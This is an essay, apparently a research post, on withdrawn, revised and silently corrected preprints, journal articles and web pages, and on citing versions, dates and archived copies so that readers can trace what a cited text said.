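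Even a specific withdrawal comment can be uninformative. Zhang and Abernethy found several that gave exactly the same reason, such as "a crucial sign error in equation 1". They suspect that arXiv once offered this wording as a template and that authors copied it without changing the details.

Readers with a vague notice can look for the error themselves, but it may be hard to find. Zhang and Abernethy tested AI models on 245 of the papers with specific comments. The best model, OpenAI's o3, identified the error that the author had named only about half the time, even with five guesses per paper. A guess counted as correct only if two AI judges, o3 itself and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, agreed that it matched. All of the models date from the first half of 2025, so a current one would probably do better.

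Notices that withdraw a paper as a duplicate also often fail to identify the earlier work. In *Beyond Correctness*, Porto (2026) looked for mathematics papers whose authors had withdrawn them because someone else had already proved the result. He searched about 2,600 withdrawn papers for phrases such as "result was already known" and found 33 candidates, 26 of which his software could process. Only 12 of the 26 named the earlier work, and most of those gave an author and publication instead of an arXiv identifier. The sample is small and depends on the phrases he searched for. Still, an author who withdraws a paper as a duplicate usually knows what it duplicates, and could save readers a search by adding one line that identifies it.

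Porto also reports that when an author withdraws a paper, arXiv deletes its source files, the text and figures from which arXiv produces the PDF. He checked 25 withdrawn papers and could not download the source of any. This conflicts with arXiv's help page, which shows source files still available for the earlier version. Pennekamp, Lohmöller and colleagues (2026), who studied the source files of 2.7 million arXiv papers, also write that source files stay public after a withdrawal. Porto may have requested the newest version of each paper, which only records the withdrawal and has no files.

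### A preprint that its author did not withdraw

These procedures work best when the author wants to withdraw. In late 2024, *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation* (Toner-Rodgers, 2024) reported that a large US company had given an AI tool for discovering materials to 1,018 scientists in random order. Those with the tool supposedly discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents. Aidan Toner-Rodgers was a doctoral student in economics at MIT, and the paper became well known before any journal published it.

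Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, two MIT economists thanked in a footnote to the paper, came to doubt the research and took their concerns to the university. According to MIT's *Assuring an accurate research record* (2025), a confidential review followed in early February 2025. MIT concluded that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and told the author to request a withdrawal from arXiv. He had not done so by 16 May. MIT then made its conclusion public, wrote to the journal that was considering the paper, and asked arXiv to mark it as withdrawn. arXiv's administrators withdrew the paper on 20 May, citing the validity of the data and incomplete requirements for ethical review.

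Toner-Rodgers could have withdrawn the paper at any time. MIT could investigate him and see evidence that outsiders couldn't, but it had no control over the arXiv page, and it wrote to arXiv that it understood only authors could request a withdrawal. arXiv's administrators could act without the author, as they had in earlier cases of plagiarism and personal attacks, but they couldn't audit a company's data. The journal had nothing to retract because it had not published the paper. Getting the paper marked took both MIT's findings and arXiv's control of the page.

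bioRxiv has a written rule for this situation. It can withdraw a paper when the author's institution reports fraud or unethical conduct, and it sends people with suspicions to the institution because it can't investigate them itself. Forums may have nobody to fill that role. An independent researcher who posts on LessWrong may have no employer that could demand the data, and moderators would have to judge the case from what is public.

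The confidential review also took time. Stanford's *Instances of Scientific Misconduct* notes that the European Central Bank and the Congressional Research Service, which advises the US Congress, had both referred to the preprint. The latter's report is dated 27 March 2025, weeks after the review began and before readers had any warning. Privacy law and university policy still prevent MIT from disclosing the review's outcome, so the public knows that MIT distrusts the data but not exactly what it found.

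The original version of the paper is still available on arXiv, as the rules require. Other sites don't always show the warning. IDEAS, an index of economics papers, lists the Toner-Rodgers paper as "revised May 2025" and prints the abstract with the 44% figure still in it. People can also keep citing a withdrawn paper even where the warning appears.

### When a text should disappear

People who relied on a discredited paper may need it to stay online so they can show that they quoted it correctly. bioRxiv gives a similar reason for keeping withdrawn papers, saying that an open record protects innocent people from accusations. Ginsparg observes that authors who repeatedly make bold claims and then withdraw them soon lose credibility. They would lose less credibility if they could erase the claims.

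Embarrassment alone is therefore a weak reason for deletion, though it deserves some consideration. One arXiv author wrote in a withdrawal comment, "I am ashamed to have written this paper". Rao and colleagues left comments about personal reasons out of the data they released, and planned to let authors have their papers excluded. The comments are still on arXiv, but nobody can use the dataset to look up thousands of embarrassed authors at once.

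The case for deletion is much stronger when the text puts someone in danger. The EA Forum post on the draft amnesty gives the example of a malaria expert who has argued for LGBT inclusion and now needs to travel for work to a country where that could make them a target. Correcting or withdrawing the post would not help, because people could still read it and connect it to its author. bioRxiv allows removal when a text endangers the public or an individual, and for legal problems such as a breach of copyright. A safety researcher who accidentally published working instructions for a dangerous attack would have a similar case for deletion.

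Authors may not know they have published something harmful. arXiv publishes the source files of about 93% of its papers along with the PDF, and these can contain private comments and unused files that never appear in the PDF. Pennekamp and colleagues searched the source files and confirmed 265 access tokens for online services, 171 passwords and 4 private keys. They also found 699 links to Google Docs that anyone could edit, and 18 cases in which a link exposed survey participants' data. These are small numbers for 2.7 million papers, but the study could not count files that arXiv had already removed.

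arXiv's usual remedy, a new version, doesn't work here because the old files stay public. Pennekamp and colleagues warned 2,660 authors of affected papers, and by March 2026 they had found 18 papers with new versions that seemed to be attempts to clean up. Seven authors told the researchers that they had uploaded a clean version, without realising that this left the old one open.

arXiv will take source files down if an author asks, according to Pennekamp and colleagues, but it doesn't document this option. It should, because removing a password from the source files costs readers of the paper nothing. The same approach would work for many other harmful texts. A server or forum can remove the dangerous passage, or the author's name, and leave the rest with a note that something is missing. If the whole text has to go, a page with the title, the date and a general reason such as "removed for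 privacy" would at least tell people who follow a citation that the source existed. Where even the title would identify someone at risk, the page can leave that out too.

Removal also doesn't erase every copy, because the Internet Archive and arXiv's bulk download service both hold the source files, and other people may have downloaded them. An author who has leaked a password should change it before asking anyone to delete the file.

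## Citing a text that may change

Authors can revise or withdraw a preprint or forum post after someone cites it. Readers can still work out what the text contained at the time if the person citing it names the version, records when they read it, saves a copy, quotes the claim, and checks for a newer version just before publishing.

### The five steps

In the invented example, a team cited the lie-detecting probe on Wednesday, two days before the researcher changed 94% to 71%. If the team wrote that "probes can now detect lies reliably" and linked to the post, nobody could tell after Friday whether the team had exaggerated, misread the post or seen a different text. If the team instead wrote that on 4 March the post reported that the probe "detects lies with 94% accuracy", and linked to both the post and a saved copy, anyone could see that the team had quoted the post correctly and that the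 post had changed.

A citation should name the version it refers to. On arXiv, *Submission Version Availability* tells authors to do this by giving the full identifier, including the version number at the end. Without that number, the link opens the newest text, which may lack the cited passage.

Leaving out the version number can also make a finding look too old. arXiv asks authors who regularly update a review to post each update as a new version of the original paper. As Ginsparg explains, the first four digits of an identifier give the year and month of submission. A finding that an author added in 2025 can therefore appear under an identifier from 2021.

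Nobody seems to have counted how many citations to arXiv papers give a version number, though including one is easy. Bloch, Rückert and Friedrich, whose study of missing publication links is discussed below, cite four arXiv preprints and give the version number for each.

A citation to a text that may change should include the date the citing author last read the passage, which may be months before the citing paper comes out. Most blogs and organisations' websites have no version numbers, so only this date ties the citation to a particular text. Without it, a reader who finds three archived copies of a page won't know which one was cited.

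**Saved copies.** A date is little help if nobody saved the text as it stood that day. A copy in a public web archive is best, because readers can open it and the citing author can't alter it. Archives sometimes fail to capture a page properly, so it helps to check that the copy includes the cited passage. A private file is a good backup, but readers have to trust whoever saved it.

A citation should include a short quotation of the claim. If it only links to a 60-page report and paraphrases loosely, readers have to guess which sentence it refers to. A quotation identifies the passage and lets readers search for the exact words in later versions and in other people's replies. When the claim includes a number, the quotation should include whatever the number depends on, such as the test set or the end date of a forecast.

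Authors should check for a newer version of a text they cite before they publish. If the team's own paper had come out a week later, they would have found the 71% by checking the post again. An author who finds a new version has to read it before changing the citation, because replacing "v1" with "v3" without reading v3 can attach a claim to a text that has dropped it.

Software that writes references can make the same sort of mistake. *BibTeX Citation Hallucinations in Scientific Publishing Agents* (2026) tested AI tools on 997 papers, many of which existed as both a preprint and a published article. It describes "version confusion", in which a model mixes fields from different versions in one reference, such as the journal's title and the preprint's year. Every field is correct for some version of the paper, so the mistake is easy to miss.

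### How often preprints change

Most arXiv papers have only one version, but a large minority have more. Klein, Farb and colleagues (2018) found that about 35% of all arXiv papers at the time had more than one version (*Comparing Published Scientific Journal Articles to Their Pre-Print Versions*). Lin, Yu and colleagues (2020) studied computer science preprints first posted between 2008 and 2017 (*How many preprints have actually been printed and why*). Among those that a journal or conference later published, 60.5% had a single version, compared with 73.0% of those that remained unpublished. *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), a study of a rhetorical habit in natural language processing papers, includes a count for recent work close to AI.

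| Papers | Share with more than one version |
| --- | --- |
| All of arXiv, about 1.2 million papers (Klein and colleagues) | 35% |
| arXiv papers matched to a journal article (Klein and colleagues) | 58% |
| Computer science, later published (Lin and colleagues) | 39.5% |
| Computer science, unpublished (Lin and colleagues) | 27.0% |
| Natural language processing, 2026 (*I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*) | 41% |

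The figure for 2026 will probably rise, because the count was complete by October and some authors will revise their papers later. Lin and colleagues' figure for published papers is less representative than it looks, because they left out papers whose titles had changed and papers whose authors had not posted an update after publication. Taken literally, the second rule would keep a single-version paper only if its author first put it on arXiv after publication.

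Averages suggest a similar rate of revision. *PreprintResolver* (Bloch, Rückert and Friedrich, 2023) reports a mean of 1.58 versions per paper across arXiv in January 2023, and 1.55 in computer science. The 15,646 articles in *CASIMIR* (2024), mainly from machine learning, robotics and language conferences, average about 3.5 versions each. But the collection includes only articles with at least two versions, so it can't show how common revision is.

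If about 40% of papers have several versions, the share of ambiguous citations among those without a version number could still be higher or lower, because citations are very unevenly spread. Lin and colleagues found a median of 10 citations for published preprints and 1 for unpublished ones. Of the unpublished preprints, 37.2% had no citations, but one, on a training method called ADADELTA, had over 3,000.

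The gap between published and unpublished papers matters little here. About 77% of Lin and colleagues' preprints were eventually published, so applying their two rates gives an overall share of roughly 37% with more than one version. Weighting each group by its median number of citations raises that to only 39%. A few heavily cited papers could change the figure much more. For example, if four out of ten papers had several versions and 100 citations each, and the other six had one version and 5 citations each, the 40% with several versions would have 93% of the citations.

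If a paper isn't revised after someone cites it, readers will find the text that was cited, even if the citation gives no version number. But the person citing it can't know at the time whether another revision will follow.

### Changed wording and changed claims

Klein and colleagues compared thousands of preprints with the journal articles they became and found that the text mostly changed very little. They scored each pair from 0 to 1 on several measures of similarity. About 80% of the papers' main texts scored above 0.9 on cosine similarity, which measures how closely the proportions of significant words match. The scores were fairly similar when the researchers used the first arXiv version instead of the latest. However, the sample was mostly physics, and more than half of the articles came from one journal, *Physics Letters B*.

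These measures are also poor at detecting the changes that matter most to someone citing a result. Another measure counts the characters an editor would have to insert, delete or replace to turn one text into the other. Changing a post's main result from 94% to 71% takes two replacements. If the post were 20,000 characters long and nothing else changed, the two versions would score 0.99995, where 1 means identical.

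*Tracking changes between preprint posting and journal publication during a pandemic* (Brierley, Nanni and colleagues, 2022) examined 184 bioRxiv and medRxiv preprints that had appeared in journals by the end of April 2020. Four annotators compared the meaning of the preprint and journal abstracts. A main conclusion had clearly changed in 17.2% of the abstracts on COVID-19 and 7.2% of the others. In one case the published conclusion contradicted the preprint. More than half of the abstracts had smaller changes that slightly altered, strengthened or softened a conclusion.

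The researchers also used the annotators' judgements to test two programs that compare text automatically. One gave higher scores to abstracts with minor changes than to those with none, but it couldn't reliably separate major changes from minor ones. Such a program can therefore show a reader where to look, but the reader still has to judge whether the claim is the same.

Results seem to change more often than conclusions. *Comparison of Preprint Postings of Randomized Clinical Trials on COVID-19* examined 119 preprints of trials that journals later published. The results for the main outcome differed substantially in 27.7% of them, but the study's conclusion differed in only 1.7%. The published version can report a smaller benefit than the preprint and still conclude that the drug works. *An evaluation of the preprints produced at the beginning of the 2022 mpox public health emergency*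 found that in 25 of 60 studies, the published abstract highlighted different results from the preprint. Most of those 25 had added results, but in 10 an existing result had changed.

These figures allow a rough guess at the risk of leaving out a version number. Suppose authors revise 40% of cited papers after the citation. If 7% of those revisions change a main conclusion, about 3% of citations will point to a different conclusion. If 28% change the main result, about 11% of citations of that result will point to a different one. This guess could easily be wrong by a factor of two or more for alignment papers, because it combines arXiv's revision rate with rates of change from medicine, where the comparison was between a preprint and a journal article. Still, it suggests that naming the version matters more when citing a number than when citing a general conclusion.

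### Preprints that a journal article has replaced

The best direct evidence that people cite superseded versions also comes from medicine. Gehanno, Grosjean and colleagues (2022), in *Reliability of citations of medRxiv preprints in articles published on COVID-19*, looked at 205 research articles that four leading medical journals published in 2020. Sixty of them cited medRxiv preprints, 182 in total, and 51 of those preprints had already appeared in a journal when the citing article came out.

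In 21 of these 51 cases, the journal article had different data from the cited preprint, and in five of the 21 it also had a different conclusion. For example, one cited preprint on hospital admissions covered 4,103 patients and reported that the odds of admission for people over 75 were 66.8 times those of a comparison group. The journal article covered 5,279 patients and reported odds 37.9 times as high.

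The researchers conclude that "more than 40%" of the cited preprints were already in a journal. That figure is too high because it is a percentage of only the 124 preprints that a journal ever published. The share of all 182 cited preprints was 28%.

Some citing authors may have checked for a journal version before one was published. For 33 of the 51 preprints, the journal article had been out for at least two months, but for the other 18 it was newer and may have appeared while the citing article was in production. Gehanno and colleagues therefore recommend checking just before submission and again when signing off the proofs.

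Even a careful author could have missed some of the journal articles. When the researchers checked in September 2021, the medRxiv pages for 20 of the 51 preprints had no mention of the journal article. The title had changed in 23 cases, so searching for the old title might not have found the article either.

Links to published versions are missing from much of arXiv as well. Bloch and colleagues found that 77.94% of its computer science preprints had neither a DOI for a published version nor a journal reference, compared with 23.27% in physics. Many of these preprints had been published. Their tool, PreprintResolver, takes an arXiv identifier and searches four academic literature databases for a published version. They tested it on 1,000 computer science preprints from before 2022 that had no publication details, and it found a match for 603.

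If the same rate holds for the other preprints of that kind, about 150,000 computer science preprints had a published version that arXiv's standard fields didn't show. That is nearly half of arXiv's computer science preprints from before 2022.

A person reading the page would often do better than software that reads only those fields. Bloch and colleagues checked 100 of the matches by hand, and in 46 cases the author had named the journal or conference in the free-text comments. All 100 had at least one plausible match, but nine had two different ones, and three of those nine included a match that was wrong or untraceable. They recommend using the tool to look up single papers and checking the answer, and advise against running it unchecked on a whole bibliography. *PreprintToPaper dataset* (2025), which links bioRxiv preprints to journal articles, handles the same uncertainty by putting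 suspected matches in a separate "gray zone".

A preprint server may hold a later version of a paper than the journal does. *Alive publication* (2021) describes a physics paper whose authors posted a fourth version on arXiv about a year after an earlier one. The journal didn't record the new version with Crossref, which registers DOIs for most academic publishers, so a reader who started from the journal's DOI would have had no sign of it. Anyone citing a paper that has both kinds of copy should check both and cite the one that contains the claim.

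In alignment research, a forum post may become an arXiv preprint and then a conference paper. No study seems to have measured how often people cite the forum post after the paper exists. Readers of the post will find a link to the paper only if the author later adds one.

### Links to ordinary web pages

Links to web pages without stored versions are at greater risk. In *Scholarly Context Adrift* (2016), Jones and colleagues studied links from scientific articles published between 1997 and 2012 to ordinary web pages, including blogs and project sites. They searched 19 web archives for copies of each page as it was when the article came out, and found one for about 30% of the links. For more than 75% of the links they could check this way, the text on the live page differed from the archived copy.

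Fewer than three quarters of the citations may have lost their support, because a page can change when its owner adds a menu or a list of recent posts while the cited sentence stays the same. Human reviewers found much less drift when Zittrain, Bowers and Stanton had them check a sample of links from *New York Times* articles for *The Paper of Record Meets an Ephemeral Web* (2021). About 13% of the links that still worked led to significantly different content. The two figures aren't directly comparable, since newspapers and scientific articles link to different kinds of pages. The rate for cited claims on alignment blogs could be lower than either figure, or much higher for pages that owners update on purpose, such as METR's table of time horizons.

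The 30% is arguably the more worrying figure. For the other 70% of the links, the researchers had no usable archived copy, so they couldn't tell whether the content had changed. Most authors who cited those pages could have avoided this by saving a copy at the time.

### Carlsmith's estimate of AI risk

One of the best-known estimates in the field shows why a version number isn't always enough. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, broke an argument about AI catastrophe into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming that the earlier ones were true. *AI Probability Trees*, a later LessWrong summary, lists them as 65%, 80%, 40%, 65%, 40% and 95%. Multiplying them gives the total:

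0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95 ≈ 0.051

"Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?" by Joseph Carlsmith originally estimated a roughly 5% chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070. In May 2022 Carlsmith added a note saying that his estimate had risen to above 10%. He left the 5% in place and put the note in the abstract, the introduction and the section on probabilities, where readers can hardly miss it.

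However, arXiv's version history doesn't record the change. Carlsmith first shared the report in April 2021 as a Google Doc, which he linked from *Draft report on existential risk from power-seeking AI*, a post on the EA Forum. The first arXiv version dates from 16 June 2022, a month after the note, and the second, from August 2024, fixed links and a typo. Both arXiv versions therefore presumably contain both figures, so a citation to "v1" doesn't show which one the citing author meant. The Google Doc gave only the 5%. One public trace of that text is a comment under the forum post, in which a reader quotes the sentence with the 5% and objects to it.

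The year is also unreliable. The title page still has "April 2021", so citing "Carlsmith (2021)" for the higher figure dates it a year too early. Citing the arXiv paper as "Carlsmith (2022)" for the 5% suggests he still held that view after he had abandoned it. The safest wording gives both figures with their dates: about 5% in April 2021, raised to above 10% in May 2022. Even the higher figure is now more than four years old and should not be presented as Carlsmith's current view.

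Later writers have handled the change in different ways. *Power-Seeking AI and Existential Risk*, a summary on the EA Forum, gives the 5% and adds that Carlsmith raised his estimate to above 10% a year later. *AI Probability Trees* introduces the old premise probabilities with a warning that "he no longer fully endorses these". The warning is welcome, but on its own it doesn't tell readers whether he now thinks the risk is higher or lower. The summary could not have updated the six premise probabilities, which still multiply to 5%, because Carlsmith's note gives a new total but no new probabilities for the premises.

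The argument also exists in more than one text. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026), a philosophy paper that examines it, states in a footnote that it takes the argument from Carlsmith's 2025 version, with two modifications, and that the 2021 report has a slightly expanded version. This footnote is a good model because an objection may apply to one wording of a premise but not another, and readers can check which wording the paper addresses.

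### Forecasts of when training text will run out

Readers need the version number to know which projection a citation of *Will We Run Out of Data?*, by Villalobos and colleagues, refers to. The paper estimates when AI developers will have used up the text available for training language models. The first arXiv version, from October 2022, projected that developers would exhaust the stock of high-quality language data before 2026. The second, from June 2024, projected that sometime between 2026 and 2032 they would train models on datasets about as large as the entire stock of public human-written text.

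The two versions have different subtitles but share one arXiv identifier. A 2023 article that gave the date as "before 2026" and linked to the paper without a version number described it correctly at the time. That link now opens the second version, which gives a later range of dates, and nothing in the citation explains the difference. Adding "v1" to the link would have prevented this.

The two dates are for different quantities, so the change isn't simply a delay of up to six years. The first version had separate forecasts for high-quality and low-quality text, and put the end of the low-quality stock between 2030 and 2050. The second version forecast a single date range for public human-written text as a whole. Readers can see that the forecasts aren't directly comparable if a citation quotes what was supposed to run out, but not if it gives only a year. The first version's date for high-quality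 text has now passed, and anyone who wants to judge that forecast will need the text from 2022.

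## Finding out whether a text has changed

A reader who suspects that a text has changed needs an earlier copy to compare with the current one. The venue, a web archive or someone who received the text by email may have one, and how much it proves depends partly on who kept it. Readers do most of this checking. Ginsparg reports that even on arXiv, which has moderators, readers are usually the ones who notice problems in a preprint.

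### Five checks

The first place to look is the venue's own version history. On arXiv, it shows what each version of a paper contained and dates it to the second. It doesn't show why anything changed, and it leaves out drafts that the author shared elsewhere first. On a site with no public history, a text that shows no sign of a change may still have been changed.

The next step is to compare the two versions with a "diff" program, which marks every line that differs between two plain-text files. In the invented study of the lie-detecting probe, it would mark the line where 94% became 71%, which a person skimming both versions could easily miss. Readers have to extract the text from a PDF first, and the program will then mark some lines where only the line breaks have moved. It does not compare images, so readers need to check charts by eye.

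If the venue keeps no public history, a web archive may have copies. The largest is the Wayback Machine, run by the nonprofit Internet Archive, which has saved web pages since 1996. Suppose it saved the probe post on 3 March, with 94%, and again on 20 March, with 71%. The number changed at some point in those 17 days, but someone who read the post on 10 March could have seen either figure.

Comparing two copies can also miss intermediate versions. *Academ-AI* (2024), which documents undisclosed use of AI in academic publishing, describes articles that contained "Regenerate response", the label of a button in ChatGPT. In one article the phrase disappeared between 27 July and 19 September 2023, with no correction notice. Another article changed at least twice. The phrase disappeared, and by 27 September 2024 the article had a statement that the author had used AI only for proofreading. By 20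 November that statement had disappeared too, so comparing only the first and last copies would not reveal it.

Mirrors, indexes and emailed copies can preserve some earlier versions of a text. A subscriber's copy of a newsletter is good evidence because the author can't change it, and copies from two subscribers are better, since one subscriber could have altered theirs. Indexes often keep an old title or abstract after the original has changed. A commenter on Retraction Watch's *‘Stealth corrections’* said that *Nature* had changed "science" to "social science research" in the title of an article called "Why doing science is difficult in India today", without adding a note. According to the commenter, PubMed, an index of medical literature, kept the old title until they complained, then updated it to match, which removed one of the few traces of the original. It is therefore wise to save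 a copy of the mirror or index page before telling anyone about a mismatch.

The last check is to ask the author, who may still have the old file and is often the only person who knows why the text changed, though readers usually can't verify the answer. A public comment is better than a private email because other people can see the question, the reply and their dates. On LessWrong, readers can also ask the site's team to open a post's stored history.

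### OpenAI's support for FrontierMath

FrontierMath is a set of very hard mathematics problems for testing AI models. Epoch AI, a research organisation that studies trends in AI, introduced it in November 2024. On 20 December OpenAI announced that its new model o3 had solved 25.2% of the problems. No earlier model had solved more than 2%.

Epoch AI submitted a fifth version of its FrontierMath paper to arXiv on the same day. The Decoder reported that it had a new footnote: "We gratefully acknowledge OpenAI for their support in creating the benchmark." In January 2025 a LessWrong user pointed out that versions 1 to 4 had no such acknowledgement. Readers could check this by opening all five versions.

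The LessWrong user also wrongly placed the fifth version right after the o3 announcement, and guessed from this that Epoch AI had agreed to keep quiet until then. In a later comment, the user explained that they had assumed this order because the two events had the same date. arXiv's time stamp showed that Epoch AI had submitted the new version about seven hours before OpenAI's livestream. The user admitted that checking the time would have been easy.

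arXiv may announce a version hours or days after the author submits it. The corrected time therefore shows that Epoch AI submitted the footnote before the livestream, but not that the public could see it by then.

The guess about an agreement was largely right, but the version history could not have confirmed it or shown what "support" meant. One commenter noted that the word could cover many things besides money. According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*, OpenAI had paid for 300 problems and owned them. It had access to all the problems and their solutions, except the solutions to 50 that Epoch AI was still finalising. Under the contract, Epoch AI needed OpenAI's permission to disclose the company's involvement. Epoch AI asked for permission before it announced the benchmark in November, and received it shortly before the o3 announcement.

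That explains the first four versions, but not what Epoch AI told the more than 60 mathematicians who contributed problems. Many of them did not know that an AI company was paying for the work. Epoch AI acknowledged that the contract had allowed it to tell them this much, and that its communication "should have been more systematic and transparent". Replying under the LessWrong post, Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI also admitted that the organisation had made a mistake and should have pushed harder for the right to be open about the partnership, particularly with the contributors.

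No one can therefore reasonably dispute the dates and wording of the disclosure, but Epoch AI is the only source for the reasons for the delay. Its account is credible, partly because it admits a failing that the contract doesn't excuse. Still, arXiv doesn't show when Epoch AI first asked for permission, or why OpenAI took until December to give it.

The same change is much harder to trace on Epoch AI's website. The page about the benchmark now ends with the acknowledgement too, but it still describes current models as solving less than 2% of the problems, which was true in November 2024. Someone who finds the page today could easily conclude that the acknowledgement was there from the start. The LessWrong user who had dated the arXiv change to the minute did not know when Epoch AI had added the acknowledgement to the website.

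### Stealth corrections in journals

Journals rarely give readers a version history like arXiv's, so people usually discover silent changes to journal articles by chance. In March 2024 René Aquarius, a neuroscience researcher at Radboud University Medical Center, noticed overlapping patterns in a figure in a 2016 article. He raised this on PubPeer, a site where people discuss published papers, and an author replied that the team was checking the original data. A month later Aquarius looked again and found a different figure, with no note about the change. The journal published a formal correction in July, after he complained.

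He and four colleagues then collected other cases in *The existence of stealth corrections in scientific literature* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2024). They call any silent revision of a published article, temporary or permanent, a stealth correction. They used cases they had found themselves, asked other volunteers who look for errors and fraud in papers, and searched PubPeer for comments containing phrases such as "no erratum", "no corrigendum" and "stealth".

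This produced 131 articles, published between 2005 and 2024. In February 2026 four of the five researchers added 32 more in a guest blog post, *Stealth corrections are still a threat to scientific integrity* (Aquarius, Schoeters and colleagues, 2026). They sort the changes into four types.

| Type of change | Examples | First count (131) | Added in 2026 (32) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Content | Figures, data, text | 92 | 8 |
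| Author information | Names added or removed, affiliations | Part of the other 39 | 1 |
| Additional information | Statements on ethics, funding or conflicts of interest | Part of the other 39 | 4 |
| Record of the editorial process | Editor's name, dates of submission or acceptance | Part of the other 39 | 19 |

In their replies, the publishers disagree with the researchers about what counts. Sixteen of the 32 new cases are articles that MDPI, a large open-access publisher, moved out of "special issues", collections on one theme with their own editors. In all 16, the editor was also an author of the article. The Directory of Open Access Journals, an index that many libraries and funders rely on, wants such articles to make up less than 25% of a special issue, and it can remove journals that break the rule. If an editor has co-written 4 of the 12 articles in an issue, the share is 33%. Moving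 two of them out cuts it to 2 out of 10, or 20%.

MDPI told Retraction Watch that these moves were not stealth corrections and needed no public notice, because they did not affect the scientific record. The findings in each article did stay the same, but a reader deciding how far to trust an article's peer review would want to know that it first appeared in an issue edited by one of its authors. The moves should still be counted as stealth corrections, though they are far less serious than replacing a figure. The researchers have found no recent cases and think MDPI may have stopped after it introduced public notices for minor corrections.

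MDPI's other three new cases are harder to defend. It anonymized a peer reviewer after people had linked them to a "review mill", a group that produces fake or formulaic reviews. MDPI cited European privacy law, and the reviewer denied having written the report.

Elsevier, another large publisher, replied to the first study that "we do not correct articles without a formal notice". The update lists three more Elsevier articles in which an image changed silently. Elsevier retracted all three 4 to 12 months after someone noticed. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), which publishes much of computer science's conference literature, removed references from three introductions to conference proceedings and heavily rewrote one of them. The ACM had publicly warned readers that the peer review of those conferences was compromised, but it did not tell them about the edits.

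Public attention led journals to act on some of the articles. According to Physics World's *Seen a paper changed without notification?* (2025), by March 2025 journals had issued correction notices for five of the first 131 articles and expressions of concern, which are formal warnings that an article may be unreliable, for nine. They had restored the original text of 17 and retracted 11. If no article is in two of these groups, journals had taken none of these steps for the other 89.

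### Why the count gives no rate

Under the researchers' definition, the 163 cases are a minimum. A case could enter the collection only if someone had seen the article before the change, looked at it again afterwards, noticed the difference and reported it where the researchers would find it. Most silent changes probably go unrecorded because nobody reads the article both before and after the change. Aquarius told his hospital's news service that nobody knows how often it happens "because it's done secretly" (Radboudumc's *Study shows stealth corrections in scientific articles*).

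Dividing 163 by the number of published articles would give a tiny and meaningless percentage, because almost none of those articles were checked for changes. The mix of cases also depends heavily on where people looked. One small publication, the *Journal of the Balkan Union of Oncology*, accounts for 76 of the first 131. Changes to content made up 70% of the first count but only 25% of the second, mainly because a batch of 16 MDPI cases had arrived too late for the first. Volunteers had registered that batch in August 2024, shortly before the first study came out, so the 32 additions are not a count of new silent changes since then.

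Tom Heyman, who has studied correction notices in psychology journals, told Retraction Watch that many silent changes to content seem important, while public notices often describe minor ones. Journals may well prefer to hide serious corrections. But volunteers mostly recheck papers that someone has already criticised, so they would find serious changes more often even if journals treated all corrections alike.

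Estimating how often texts are silently revised would require a random sample of texts with every version of each. That is difficult for journals but feasible for arXiv, and perhaps for LessWrong. A researcher could draw 500 posts at random, retrieve all their versions, and count how many had a factual claim changed without a note. Nobody seems to have done this for any forum where alignment researchers publish.

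### Gaps in web archives

Readers can often see earlier versions of blogs and organisations' websites only if a web archive saved them. A Pew Research Center study cited by the Internet Archive found that 38% of web pages from 2013 were no longer accessible a decade later. One of the Archive's data scientists found that the Wayback Machine had preserved roughly 15% of the pages in the study that had disappeared.

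An archive's coverage can also drop suddenly. Deck and Tameez (2025), in *The Wayback Machine’s snapshots of news homepages plummet*, counted copies of 100 major news sites' homepages in two periods of about four and a half months, before and after mid-May 2025. The number fell by 87%, from 1.2 million to 148,628, according to Gizmodo's summary of their report. Mark Graham, the Wayback Machine's director, confirmed that some archiving projects had broken down in May. A missing copy of a page from that summer therefore doesn't necessarily mean that its owner blocked the archive.

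The average number of copies per homepage fell from about 89 a day to about 11, which is still enough to date most changes to within a few hours if the copies are evenly spread. A researcher's blog may have only a few copies a year, or none.

Many news publishers began to block web archives because they feared that AI companies would collect their articles there instead of from the publishers' own sites. Techdirt's *News Publishers Are Now Blocking The Internet Archive* reports that *The New York Times* is "hard blocking" the Archive's crawlers, the programs that visit pages and save them. *The Guardian* has restricted access to its articles but still lets the Archive show its regional homepages and topic pages. *USA Today* is also blocking the Archive, according to Lozo's *News outlets like NYT and USA Today are blocking the Internet Archive's Wayback Machine* (2026). The Internet Archive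 replies that publishers have acted out of fear, and quotes a journalist who found that none of them could identify an AI company that had taken their content this way.

In May 2026 Nieman Lab, which reports on journalism, counted 382 news sites that blocked at least one crawler connected with the Internet Archive, over 50% more than in January (heise online's *Fighting AI training*). Most were local and regional American newspapers. The count relied on robots.txt, a file in which a site lists the crawlers it disallows, so it could include sites that block one crawler but admit another, and miss sites that block crawlers by technical means without listing them.

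At least one large forum, Reddit, also blocks the Wayback Machine, according to MediaPost's *Not In Our Back Yard*. Nobody seems to have counted how many AI companies, research organisations or alignment blogs do the same. People who expect to need a page's history, such as those who track AI companies' safety policies, have to save copies themselves, because an archive may not save the page at the right moment.

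### Whether an archived copy can change

An archive stores a page's files, and its software rebuilds the page each time someone opens it. People often treat the rebuilt page as a photograph of the original, but it can differ from what was published, either by accident or because someone set out to deceive.

The most common error in an archived page is that its parts come from different dates. If an archive saved the text in March but has no copy of the chart from before June, it shows the March text with the June chart. An archived copy is therefore better evidence for a page's wording than for its images, which matters for a page such as METR's table of time horizons, where most people look at the chart.

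A website's owner may also be able to change an archived copy deliberately. Kirchner, Tsoukaladelis and colleagues (2025), in *The Power to Never Be Wrong*, tested eight web archives, including the Wayback Machine, with websites they had built for the purpose. In seven of the eight, an owner could design a page so that its archived copy would change after being saved. All eight had at least one weakness that let an owner interfere with what the archive stored or displayed. For example, an owner may be able to recognise an archive's crawler and show it a different page from the one readers see.

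The researchers told the archives about these problems in April 2025. Seven replied, and Perma.cc, an archive run by a Harvard library group, had made several repairs by the time the study came out. The researchers showed what a skilled owner could do, but they didn't estimate how many have done it. The owner would also have to prepare the page before the archive saved it, so a blogger who regrets an ordinary post from last year can't use this method to alter existing copies.

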